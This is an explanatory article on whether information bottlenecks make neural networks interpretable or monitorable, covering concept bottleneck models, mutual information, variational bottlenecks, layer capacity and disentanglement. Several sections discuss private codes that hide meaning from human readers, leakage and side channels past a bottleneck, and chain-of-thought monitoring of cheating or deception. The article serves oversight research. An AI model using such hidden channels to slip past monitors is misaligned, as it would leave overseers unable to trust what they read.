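# Can Information Bottlenecks Make Neural Networks Interpretable or Monitorable?

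## What is a bottleneck, and what is it meant to force?

An information bottleneck is a narrow point in a neural network that information must pass through to reach the output. It may be a short vector of numbers, a list of named concepts or a paragraph of English. The idea comes from the theory of data compression, and researchers in AI interpretability and safety have adopted it to try to make networks easier to understand. A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the vectors of numbers it produces along the way, called activations, have no labels. A doctor who wants to know why a network graded an X-ray as severe, or an engineer who suspects that a language model is cheating on a test, learns very little from looking at the activations. If everything the output depends on had to pass through a few items that people can read, the doctor or engineer could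 read those instead.

Training usually adjusts the parts of the network before and after the bottleneck together, mainly to make the output correct. A network can produce correct outputs in ways that the readable items do not reveal.

### A model that must name its findings

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that grades the severity of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The dataset has 36,369 examples in which radiologists graded severity on a four-level scale and scored ten findings, including bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space. The first half of the network, the encoder, takes the image and produces ten scores, one for each finding. These scores are the code. The second half, the decoder, takes only these scores and produces the grade. A decoder is called a predictor when its output is a label, as it is here. If g is the encoder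 and f the decoder, the output for an image x is f(g(x)), so the prediction relies on the image "entirely through the bottleneck".

The arrangement also lets people change the code. A radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that one score and have the decoder recompute the grade. She can interpret the result of this intervention only if the decoder uses the score in the same sense she does.

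### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

To state how much passes through a code one needs a unit. The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all values x and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. If the four arthritis grades are equally common, the next patient's grade has an entropy of 2 bits. If 97 patients in 100 share one grade and the other three grades have one patient each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, since a guess would nearly always be right.

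Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For an input X and a code Z,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, write the same quantity as H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z), which makes its symmetry plain: Z tells as much about X as X tells about Z. It follows that I(X;Z) can never exceed H(Z). A code that consists of a single yes or no about bone spurs conveys at most one bit about the image, however many pixels the image has.

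The guarantee that a bottleneck offers rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Write Ŷ for the network's output, and suppose that the output depends on the input only through the code, so that anyone who knows Z learns nothing more about Ŷ from seeing X as well. Then

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z).

We can prove this by splitting the information that Z and Ŷ together provide about X, starting with either variable, which gives I(X;Z) + I(X;Ŷ|Z) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(X;Z|Ŷ). By assumption, I(X;Ŷ|Z) is zero, and I(X;Z|Ŷ) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Ŷ).

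So if the ten findings were plain yes-or-no answers, there would be 1,024 possible codes. However the decoder was trained, the grade could reflect at most ten bits of information about the image, and two patients with the same ten answers would get the same grade, or at least the same odds of each grade. But the assumption is strict, and a single extra connection that carries part of the image past the code breaks it. The inequality also limits only information about X. A decoder that is itself a large language model can write ten pages from a one-bit code, because the rest of the content comes from what it learned in training. The inequality doesn't limit which bits go through, and a narrow layer doesn't by itself set a tight limit on how many do, since ten real numbers can carry far more than ten bits.

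### The information bottleneck objective

Which bits ought to go through? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, began from the observation that compression has no right answer until somebody decides what matters. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it is a poor summary for anyone who wants to identify the speaker. Their solution was to name a second variable Y, the thing one wants to know about, and to choose the encoder that minimises

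I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit of the input that the code retains. The second rewards each bit that the code gives about Y, and β sets the weight of this reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0, mapping every input to a single codeword minimizes the objective. As β grows without limit, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that the data processing inequality implies I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so a summary of the X-ray cannot contain more information about the disease than the X-ray does.

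Y is the true target, such as the grade a radiologist assigned, not the network's output Ŷ. Tishby and his co-authors point out that their code is computed from X and plays no part in generating Y. A high I(Z;Y) therefore means that somebody could predict the target well from the code, but it doesn't show what a particular decoder does with that code.

Mutual information is hard to measure in a large network, so practical bottlenecks use an easier substitute. In the variational form that Murphy and Bassett use, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes for each input, and training penalises that distribution's divergence from a fixed distribution shared by all inputs. Murphy and Bassett object to the usual placement of the bottleneck, after the network has processed the complete input, because even a one-bit code may then depend on arbitrarily complicated interactions between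 parts of the input without increasing the penalty. They instead put a separate bottleneck on each component of the input. In a test on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs, gradually tightening these bottlenecks showed which inputs mattered most to the circuit's output.

### Passage, economy and a shared reading

People who expect a bottleneck to make a network understandable tend to conflate properties that need separate evidence. One is that all the information the output takes from the input passes through the code. An engineer can establish this by inspecting the architecture, and the data processing inequality then applies.

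A bottleneck is also meant to force economy, meaning that the code holds nothing beyond what is needed. The network's wiring does not guarantee this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training of such models requires each component of the code to hold everything about its concept, but does not require it to hold only that. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. The paper's remedy is to penalise any information a component carries about the input beyond its own concept. The information bottleneck objective does not do this by itself, because it treats whatever helps to predict Y as needed. If a patient's age helps to predict the grade, a trace of age hidden in the bone-spur score counts as useful information, even though age is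 not part of what a radiologist means by "bone spur".

People most want a shared reading, in which a person takes each item in the code to mean what it means in the decoder's computation. A model can have both passage and economy without it. Suppose an X-ray model has both, and we swap the positions of its bone-spur and joint-space scores as they leave the encoder, keep the labels where they were, and swap the scores back inside the decoder. Every grade stays the same, and everything still passes through the code. I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are also unchanged, because mutual information depends on which inputs the code distinguishes, not on what the codewords are called. But a radiologist who reads the labels will now mistake one finding for the other in every patient. The objective of Tishby and his co-authors gives no reason to prefer the original model to the scrambled one. Koh and colleagues tie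 each label to its finding with additional training that pulls each score towards the radiologists' own score for that finding.

Codes made of text have an advantage here because English words have meanings before training starts, but training can erode those meanings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small pairs of this kind on template sentences, so that the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the pair came to rely on false wording in the descriptions, and altering that wording made the reconstruction worse. When Dingeto replaced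 the reconstructor with an independently trained one, the reconstructions still depended on the true claims but hardly depended on the false wording, so the reliance on false wording was a convention specific to the original pair.

These were toy models on synthetic text, and the result need not carry over to larger ones. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) looked for a private convention in one released full-size pair by having a model outside the pair reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. If the exact wording had carried a hidden message, rewording should have damaged the reconstruction badly. It did 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of a different activation would have. Ordinary training can produce a private convention but does not always do so, so each system needs its own test.

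### A bottleneck in the model and a bottleneck in its reader

The X-ray model and the natural language autoencoder have their bottlenecks in different places. In the X-ray model, the code lies on the only route from the image to the grade, so it constrains the grading itself. The autoencoder is an activation reader, a separate system attached to a finished model. It turns an activation into text, and according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the reconstructor recovers the activation "from that text alone". But the language model under study never receives the text and computes with its full activations as usual.

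Some activation readers use a learned dictionary as their code instead of prose. Sparse autoencoders, an older method, express an activation as a weighted sum of vectors from such a dictionary, and researchers work out afterwards what each vector stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the newer method, natural language autoencoders, as replacing the dictionary with ordinary English. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a reader that combines a learned dictionary with a decoder that answers questions. At each position in a text, their encoder takes an activation of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder receives those concepts and an English question about the model's behaviour. Because the encoder has no access to the question and the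 decoder has no direct access to the activations, a person can trace any answer to a short list of concepts.

The data processing inequality holds for this reader, but it limits only the reader's answer. Huang and colleagues report that the language model typically cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, whereas their decoder cites legal liability, and that concepts about liability were active. They take this to suggest that liability was a hidden factor in the refusal. It may have been, and the active concepts are evidence that the activation contained something about liability. But the refusal did not pass through the 16 concepts, so the reader's bottleneck cannot establish what the refusal depended on.

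An accurate answer from a reader may not even depend on the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks used to evaluate such readers, the descriptions appear to add nothing to what the reader could get from the original input text.

### Interpretable and monitorable

A code is interpretable if a person understands it. It is monitorable if a monitor, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, can detect a given property from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. The code here is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. A monitor does not need the text to record every step of the computation. On its alignment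 blog, OpenAI gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning. Let A be the property to detect, X the prompt and Z the written reasoning. Reading Z as well as X can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(A;Z|X)), where I(A;Z|X) is the information Z carries about A beyond what X provides. If that is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't help detect A. This can happen even when the reasoning is informative about the output in general. For example, it might determine every variable name in a program but contain nothing about whether the program cheats on its tests.

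Actual monitors perform worse than the best possible one. One cause that Anwar and colleagues identify is an "information gap", in which the monitor fails to interpret what the text conveys about the coming output. A copy of the monitored model has no such gap, so it might detect cheating in reasoning that no person could decipher. Such reasoning would be monitorable without being interpretable. A bottleneck can also be interpretable without being monitorable, as when a radiologist fully understands all ten findings but cannot tell from them that the encoder relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

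### Five kinds of bypass

A bypass is any way the output comes to depend on something other than what a person reads in the code. In posterior collapse, the code carries no information about the input, and the decoder ignores the code. Leakage is information in a concept's score or vector beyond the concept it is named for, such as the patient's age in the decimals of a bone-spur score. A side channel is a path from input to output that does not go through the code. Koh and colleagues note that where one exists, nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation. A private code is a convention between encoder and decoder that gives a readable message a second meaning that its human reader does not see. In decoder inference, the decoder uses its own knowledge to fill in what the code does not state.

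## How much information can pass through a narrow layer?

The knee X-ray model reduces an image with many thousands of pixels to ten scores, but each score is a real number, which can hold any amount of data in its decimal places. Suppose the encoder gives a patient a bone-spur score of 0.7361. The first two digits could grade the bone spur while the last two record that the patient is 61 years old. With enough further digits, the encoder could append the brightness of every pixel, and a decoder that had learned the scheme could rebuild the image from this one score. The limit on how much information a code can carry therefore comes from how finely the decoder can tell one value from another, not from the number of dimensions.

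### Layers without noise

Most networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same code. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that when such a network has continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply a smooth increasing function such as the sigmoid or tanh, and it holds however few neurons the layer has. The ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, is an exception because it can merge many inputs into one code.

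A real dataset has finitely many examples, so the information is finite, but it is hardly more useful as a measure. If N equally common examples all receive different codes, I(X;Z) is log₂ N bits, whether the codes are far apart or differ only in the tenth decimal place. A small change to the weights does not change this value unless it makes two codes merge or separate. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot optimize the value.

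This problem undermined an influential account of deep learning, which held that networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that they do well on new examples because of the compression. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* reports that these claims do not hold in general. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) traced the apparent compression to the measurement method. Researchers had sorted each neuron's output into bins to get a finite number that could change. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with finer bins on a network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, and the estimates settled at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, which meant the network had kept all the information throughout. With coarser bins, the estimate had fallen because the layer's outputs for inputs of the same class moved closer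 together until they shared a bin. They point out that a deterministic network can hold its input in "arbitrarily fine variations" of a layer's output.

### Precision, alphabets and noise

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice there is a limit on how much information a layer can carry, though it is very high. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has a nominal size of 65,536 bits. The language model Llama-3.1-8B reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. One token can therefore carry at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and a 500-token text at most about 8,500. The vector's nominal size is almost eight times that, so a page of prose describing the activations is a much narrower channel than the activations themselves.

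The nominal size counts every bit pattern as a separate message, but a network cannot use them all. Some patterns represent numbers far outside the network's normal operating range. Others differ so slightly from each other that rounding in later layers erases the difference.

A discrete code that can take K values carries at most log₂ K bits. Rounding each of the ten X-ray scores to one of four levels leaves 4¹⁰ possible codes, or at most 20 bits. The activation reader of Huang and colleagues picks 16 concepts out of 32,768. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to do this, so the choice of concepts can convey up to about 196 bits at each position, and the strength of each concept adds more if the decoder receives it. Rounding imposes this kind of limit only if it happens inside the network. Binning the scores only to measure them, as in the dispute over compression, does not change the values the decoder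 receives.

Noise also creates a limit, because it makes nearby values indistinguishable. Let S be the encoder's output in one dimension, with variance P, and let the decoder receive T = S + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then

I(S;T) = h(T) − h(N),

where h is the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. For a given variance v, the Gaussian distribution has the largest h, namely ½ log₂(2πe·v). Since T has variance P + σ²,

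I(S;T) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πe·σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²).

The ratio P/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. The right-hand side is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, and S reaches this capacity when it is Gaussian. If every dimension has its own independent noise at the same ratio, the total capacity is the sum of the capacities of the dimensions.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits per dimension | 10 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
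|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 33 | 13,636 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 66 | 27,214 |

One dimension with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000 carries more information than ten dimensions with a ratio of 1, and 4,096 very noisy dimensions together carry less than two tokens' worth.

Noise limits how much information passes through a layer only if the encoder's outputs are also bounded. Otherwise, training can make the outputs larger to offset the noise. Doubling their size quadruples the signal-to-noise power ratio, which at high ratios adds about one bit per dimension. A tanh function, for example, keeps the outputs between −1 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then limits each neuron to at most 3.3 bits.

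A limit of this kind can have little effect on accuracy. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers of networks that classify handwritten digits. On average, the networks made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly reports that tanh networks with noise of around 0.01 have internal representations that closely resemble those of noiseless networks. These networks evidently did not rely on very small differences in their activations. But noise of 0.01 still allows up to 6.6 bits per neuron, which is enough to convey a patient's approximate age.

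### The variational information bottleneck

Somebody has to choose the noise level, and a single level may not suit every dimension. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, let training choose it. For each input x their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the code, and the system draws the code at random from that Gaussian distribution. The information in the code is

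I(X;Z) = E[log₂ p(z|x) − log₂ p(z)],

where E is the average over inputs and codes. The encoder supplies p(z|x), the distribution of codes for one input. The other term, p(z), is the distribution of codes over all inputs, and computing it would mean averaging over every possible X-ray. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding and subtracting log₂ r(z) gives

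E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The left-hand side is therefore an upper bound on I(X;Z), and it exceeds I(X;Z) by the KL divergence between p(z) and r(z).

For Gaussian distributions, the penalty in each dimension is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2) bits.

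The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which makes the code pure noise. To convey anything, the encoder must move the means away from zero, which increases μ², or reduce the noise, which increases −ln σ². It can no longer raise its signal above the noise without increasing the penalty. The penalty also agrees with the channel formula when the means vary across inputs as a Gaussian with variance 1 − σ². The average penalty is then ½ log₂(1/σ²), which is the capacity at a signal-to-noise ratio of (1 − σ²)/σ².

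Training then minimises the decoder's prediction error plus β times this penalty. Here a larger β gives a less detailed code, whereas in Tishby and his co-authors' formula it allows a more detailed one. In a test on handwritten digits with a 256-dimensional code, the best setting had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits, at least three times the 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to name one of ten digits. When a stronger penalty pushed the information below 3.3 bits, the error rate rose sharply. When β approached zero, the encoder added almost no noise and the network became nearly deterministic again.

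The bound is an average, so an unusual input may use many more bits than a typical one. It also holds only while noise is being added. If a model is trained with noise but its decoder is later given only the means, to get steadier predictions, the code is deterministic again and has no useful limit on its information. The same penalty appears in latent-variable models, where it can lead the encoder to send no information about the input.

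### A text in a single vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector's nominal size a language model can read. They used several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers and normally stand for one token each. They froze the model's weights, placed one extra vector in front of a text, and adjusted only that vector until the model could predict the text from it. Each text needed its own run of up to 5,000 optimization steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts.

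A single vector could store 1,568 tokens of a book, which the model reproduced with 99% accuracy. The same number of tokens fit when the text was fan fiction that appeared after October 2024, too late for the model's training data, so the model had not just memorised the books. The limit for random words was only 792 tokens. But the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount in both cases, about 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 bits for the random words. The model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector, so a similar number of bits covers more tokens. Even the books used only about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits, and the vector takes up slightly more disk space than the text.

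The accuracy figure assumes that the model sees the correct preceding tokens. When it has to write the text unaided, one early mistake can cause errors in all the text after it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for 1,568-token texts gave 99.96% accuracy with the correct tokens supplied but reproduced only 40% of the text on average without them. They then lengthened each text one token at a time, stopping when the reproduction was no longer perfect. This stricter method still reached 1,438 tokens on average, so a vector can indeed store a long text.

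These experiments show that such vectors exist and that a model can read them without being trained to, but not that an encoder could produce them. An encoder has to turn any text into a code using one fixed set of weights, without searching separately for each one. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) calls the resulting loss the amortization gap, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that more training data did not close it in sparse autoencoders. In text compression the gap is large. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reproduced texts of about 200 tokens exactly, each from a single vector fitted to that text, while a system with a trained encoder scored only about 0.6 out of 1 for word overlap with the original on texts of similar length.

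One reason may be that the fitted vectors follow no evident pattern that an encoder could learn. Kuratov and colleagues fitted the same text repeatedly from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors were little more alike than vectors for different texts. Tarasov and colleagues, using a smaller model, fitted a shared 256-dimensional space to 50 texts and could store 742 tokens per vector in it. When they fitted vectors for 50 new texts in the same space, the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

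Trained encoders might still be able to hide a lot of information. The model in these experiments was frozen, whereas an encoder and decoder that train together can learn a shared code. A bypass may also need very few bits, since seven are enough to encode a patient's age in years.

### Information that a reader can use

A vector's capacity also depends on the model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained what was left, and repeated the experiment. The vector had 4,096 numbers each time, but one layer could recover 97 tokens from it, two layers 184, four layers 400 and the full model 1,438. In the other models they tested, more layers mostly recovered more tokens, though in one case an eight-layer version recovered more than the full model.

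A model may also be able to reproduce text from a vector without being able to use the information in it. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a fitted vector before the text it encoded, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing a plausible continuation fell from 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still in the input.

Mutual information ignores such differences because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods available to the reader. For a code Z and a property Y,

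H_V(Y|Z) = min E[−log₂ f(Y|Z)], taking the minimum over all f in V,

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

Here f(Y|Z) is the probability that the reader's method assigns to the true value of Y given Z, and H_V(Y) is the corresponding uncertainty for a reader who has not seen Z. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

In the bone-spur example with a score of 0.7361, suppose Y is whether the patient is over 60, both answers are equally common, and the first two digits carry no information about age. A decoder trained to read the last two digits predicts Y with certainty, so it has one bit of usable information. A radiologist whose screen shows 0.73 can only guess, so she has zero usable information. If a program printed the last two digits as an age, her usable information would rise to one bit, even though the program adds no information beyond what is in the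 score. Usable information therefore does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create it.

Unlike mutual information, the measure also detects the swapped labels from the first section, because the swap changes what a radiologist who trusts the names can predict. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for individual cases that is negative when a reader would have predicted better by ignoring the code.

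Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if V is simple enough, for example if it contains only linear predictors. Nobody can write down the set of predictions a radiologist is able to make, so any estimate for a human reader has to use a stand-in, such as a simple classifier or another language model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This measure also depends on the observer.

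For any reader who already knows how common each value of Y is, usable information cannot exceed I(Z;Y), and therefore cannot exceed the capacity of the code. Noise and rounding inside the network therefore limit what both the decoder and a person can learn from the code. If the network itself rounded the bone-spur score to two decimal places, neither could recover the patient's age from the two digits that were removed. The encoder could still shift the remaining digits slightly for older patients, and a radiologist could not distinguish that shift from a slightly larger bone spur.

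## Does compression produce concepts that people recognise?

A capacity limit does not determine what the encoder uses its bits for, but many researchers have hoped that a tight enough limit would push it towards the factors a person would use to describe the input. Two photographs of a chair may differ in thousands of pixels, but a person could describe most of the difference by saying that the chair has moved, turned or changed colour. If a list of such factors is also the shortest code, a network that has to compress its input should find it without any labels. In *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, the blogger hisku describes this as the hope behind bottleneck designs.

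### The β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a noisy code. It uses the same encoder and penalty as the variational information bottleneck, but its decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label. The decoder can also generate new images from codes sampled from the fixed Gaussian r(z), which VAE researchers call the prior.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, analyse a version that multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1. Training maximises

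E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)),

where p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the input x given the code z. They call a code disentangled if each dimension responds to changes in one factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. In a disentangled code for chairs, one number would depend on the chair's colour and another on its angle.

*FAVAE* (2019) splits the average penalty into three terms, which shows what a larger β discourages:

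I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ ∏ p(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(p(zⱼ) ‖ r(zⱼ)).

Here zⱼ is one dimension of the code. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. A larger β therefore also penalises dependence between dimensions.

Burgess and colleagues trained both kinds of model on images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four dimensions, and small changes to the code sometimes made the spot jump or appear twice. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two dimensions, and small changes to the code moved the spot smoothly.

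Burgess and colleagues suggest that dimensions line up with factors because factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. If a shape is a few pixels out of place, almost every pixel near its edge is wrong, so position is worth encoding first. In a test with simple shapes, they raised the capacity gradually. At 4.5 bits, the reconstructions had only the position right. The right size had appeared by about 10 bits, the right shape by 22 and the right rotation by 34. But they gave this model the true factors as its input, so it only had to learn how precisely to transmit each one. The test therefore shows which factors a model would encode first if it had already separated them.

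### Two codes for the same data

Suppose that a VAE trained on unlabelled knee X-rays happens to use z₁ for the size of bone spurs and z₂ for the width of the joint space, and suppose for simplicity that the two vary independently. Now define

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

This rotates the code by 45 degrees. A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction looks the same after a rotation, so z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same X-rays with the same probabilities. But z₂′ increases with both spur size and joint space width, a combination radiologists have no name for. Nobody can tell from the X-rays alone which model is right.

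Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove more generally, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that for any prior with independent dimensions, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new dimension depend on every old one. This includes priors that a rotation would alter, such as a uniform distribution over a square. Learning disentangled codes from unlabelled data is therefore impossible unless the method has built-in preferences, or inductive biases, that happen to suit the data.

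The β-VAE has one such preference, and the explanation by Burgess and colleagues depends on it. The encoder adds independent noise to each dimension. If spurs and joint space need different precision, with noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², then rotating the code by 45° gives the noise a covariance of (σ₁² − σ₂²)/2 between the new dimensions. The encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so it does better with the original axes. When the two variances are equal, the covariance is zero and the preference disappears. This happened in the experiment with shapes, where horizontal and vertical position always received equal capacity. An encoder could therefore mix two findings that need equal precision without doing any worse. The preference also depends on how much a factor helps to reconstruct pixels, and a small fracture may change very few pixels even when it matters a great deal to a doctor.

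### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem leaves open whether the biases built into the existing methods work in practice. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random seeds per combination. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Every model had a ten-dimensional code. The images were mostly simple shapes, cars and toys with known factors, so the researchers could score how well each code separated those factors.

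On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often beat a run with a good one.

Such variation matters because the scores that identify good runs require the true factors, which somebody with unlabelled data does not have. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the scores and anything they could measure without labels, such as reconstruction error. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one labelled data set and using them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials.

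A higher penalty made the noisy codes less correlated across dimensions. However, researchers usually read the means and ignore the noise, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty increased. The study covered only small, artificial images and a fixed range of settings, so a better approach may exist. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) refines these objectives by combining the β-VAE and a related method in one formula, with a separate weight on total correlation. Its prior is the same standard Gaussian for every input, so the impossibility result still applies.

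### What can rule out the mixed code

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that no VAE with a single fixed prior is identifiable, but that a VAE can become nearly identifiable with an extra observed variable u. This variable could be a class label, the time of a measurement, the previous data point in a series, or a record of which intervention an experimenter made.

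Recovering the original factors depends on assuming that they are independent of each other once u is known, and that their distributions change with u in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in one group of patients, but in another group z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated code fits the first group as well as the original does. In the second group, z₁′ and z₂′ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which violates the independence assumption and rules out the rotated code. If only the averages differed between the groups, rotation would never create a correlation, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the factors remain mixed in this Gaussian case.

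Their theorem also requires that different factor values never produce the same noise-free data, and that u takes enough different values. If there are n factors and u controls k parameters of each one's distribution, u needs nk + 1 values, so ten factors whose mean and variance both change would need 21. Given unlimited data and successful training, the model then recovers the true factors, except that their order is unknown and each may be on a stretched or otherwise distorted scale.

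In a simulation with five hidden sources and 40 time segments, the codes from Khemakhem and colleagues' model had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and another variant all failed to recover them.

The simulated data was generated to satisfy the assumption, but real data may not satisfy it. Arthritis tends to cause bone spurs and a narrowed joint together, so the two would probably remain correlated within any age group or hospital. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof, so the theorem gives no guarantee for text. Even when the theorem holds, a person has to work out which dimension represents the bone spur.

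### What trained agents do with symbols

A channel made of discrete symbols avoids the rotation problem and looks more like language. In several experiments, researchers have trained pairs of networks to communicate with initially meaningless symbols, rewarding the networks only for success at a task.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network saw an object, and the other had two rounds to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each round, the second network sent a symbol and received one in reply. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three versions of the game, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training objects.

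| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. With 12, it could have used one symbol for each attribute value, but the meaning of a symbol changed with the task and the round. Symbols kept a fixed meaning only in the most restricted version, where, for example, one particular reply to a question about colour always meant blue.

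Two answers from a set of four symbols carry at most 4 bits, exactly enough to distinguish the 16 possible pairs of values. But capacity alone cannot explain the readable code, because the 16 pairs could be assigned to the 16 messages in any order. Removing the answerer's memory probably mattered more, because the answerer could no longer use a symbol differently in the second round. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Their results also rest on only 12 test objects, according to *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019).

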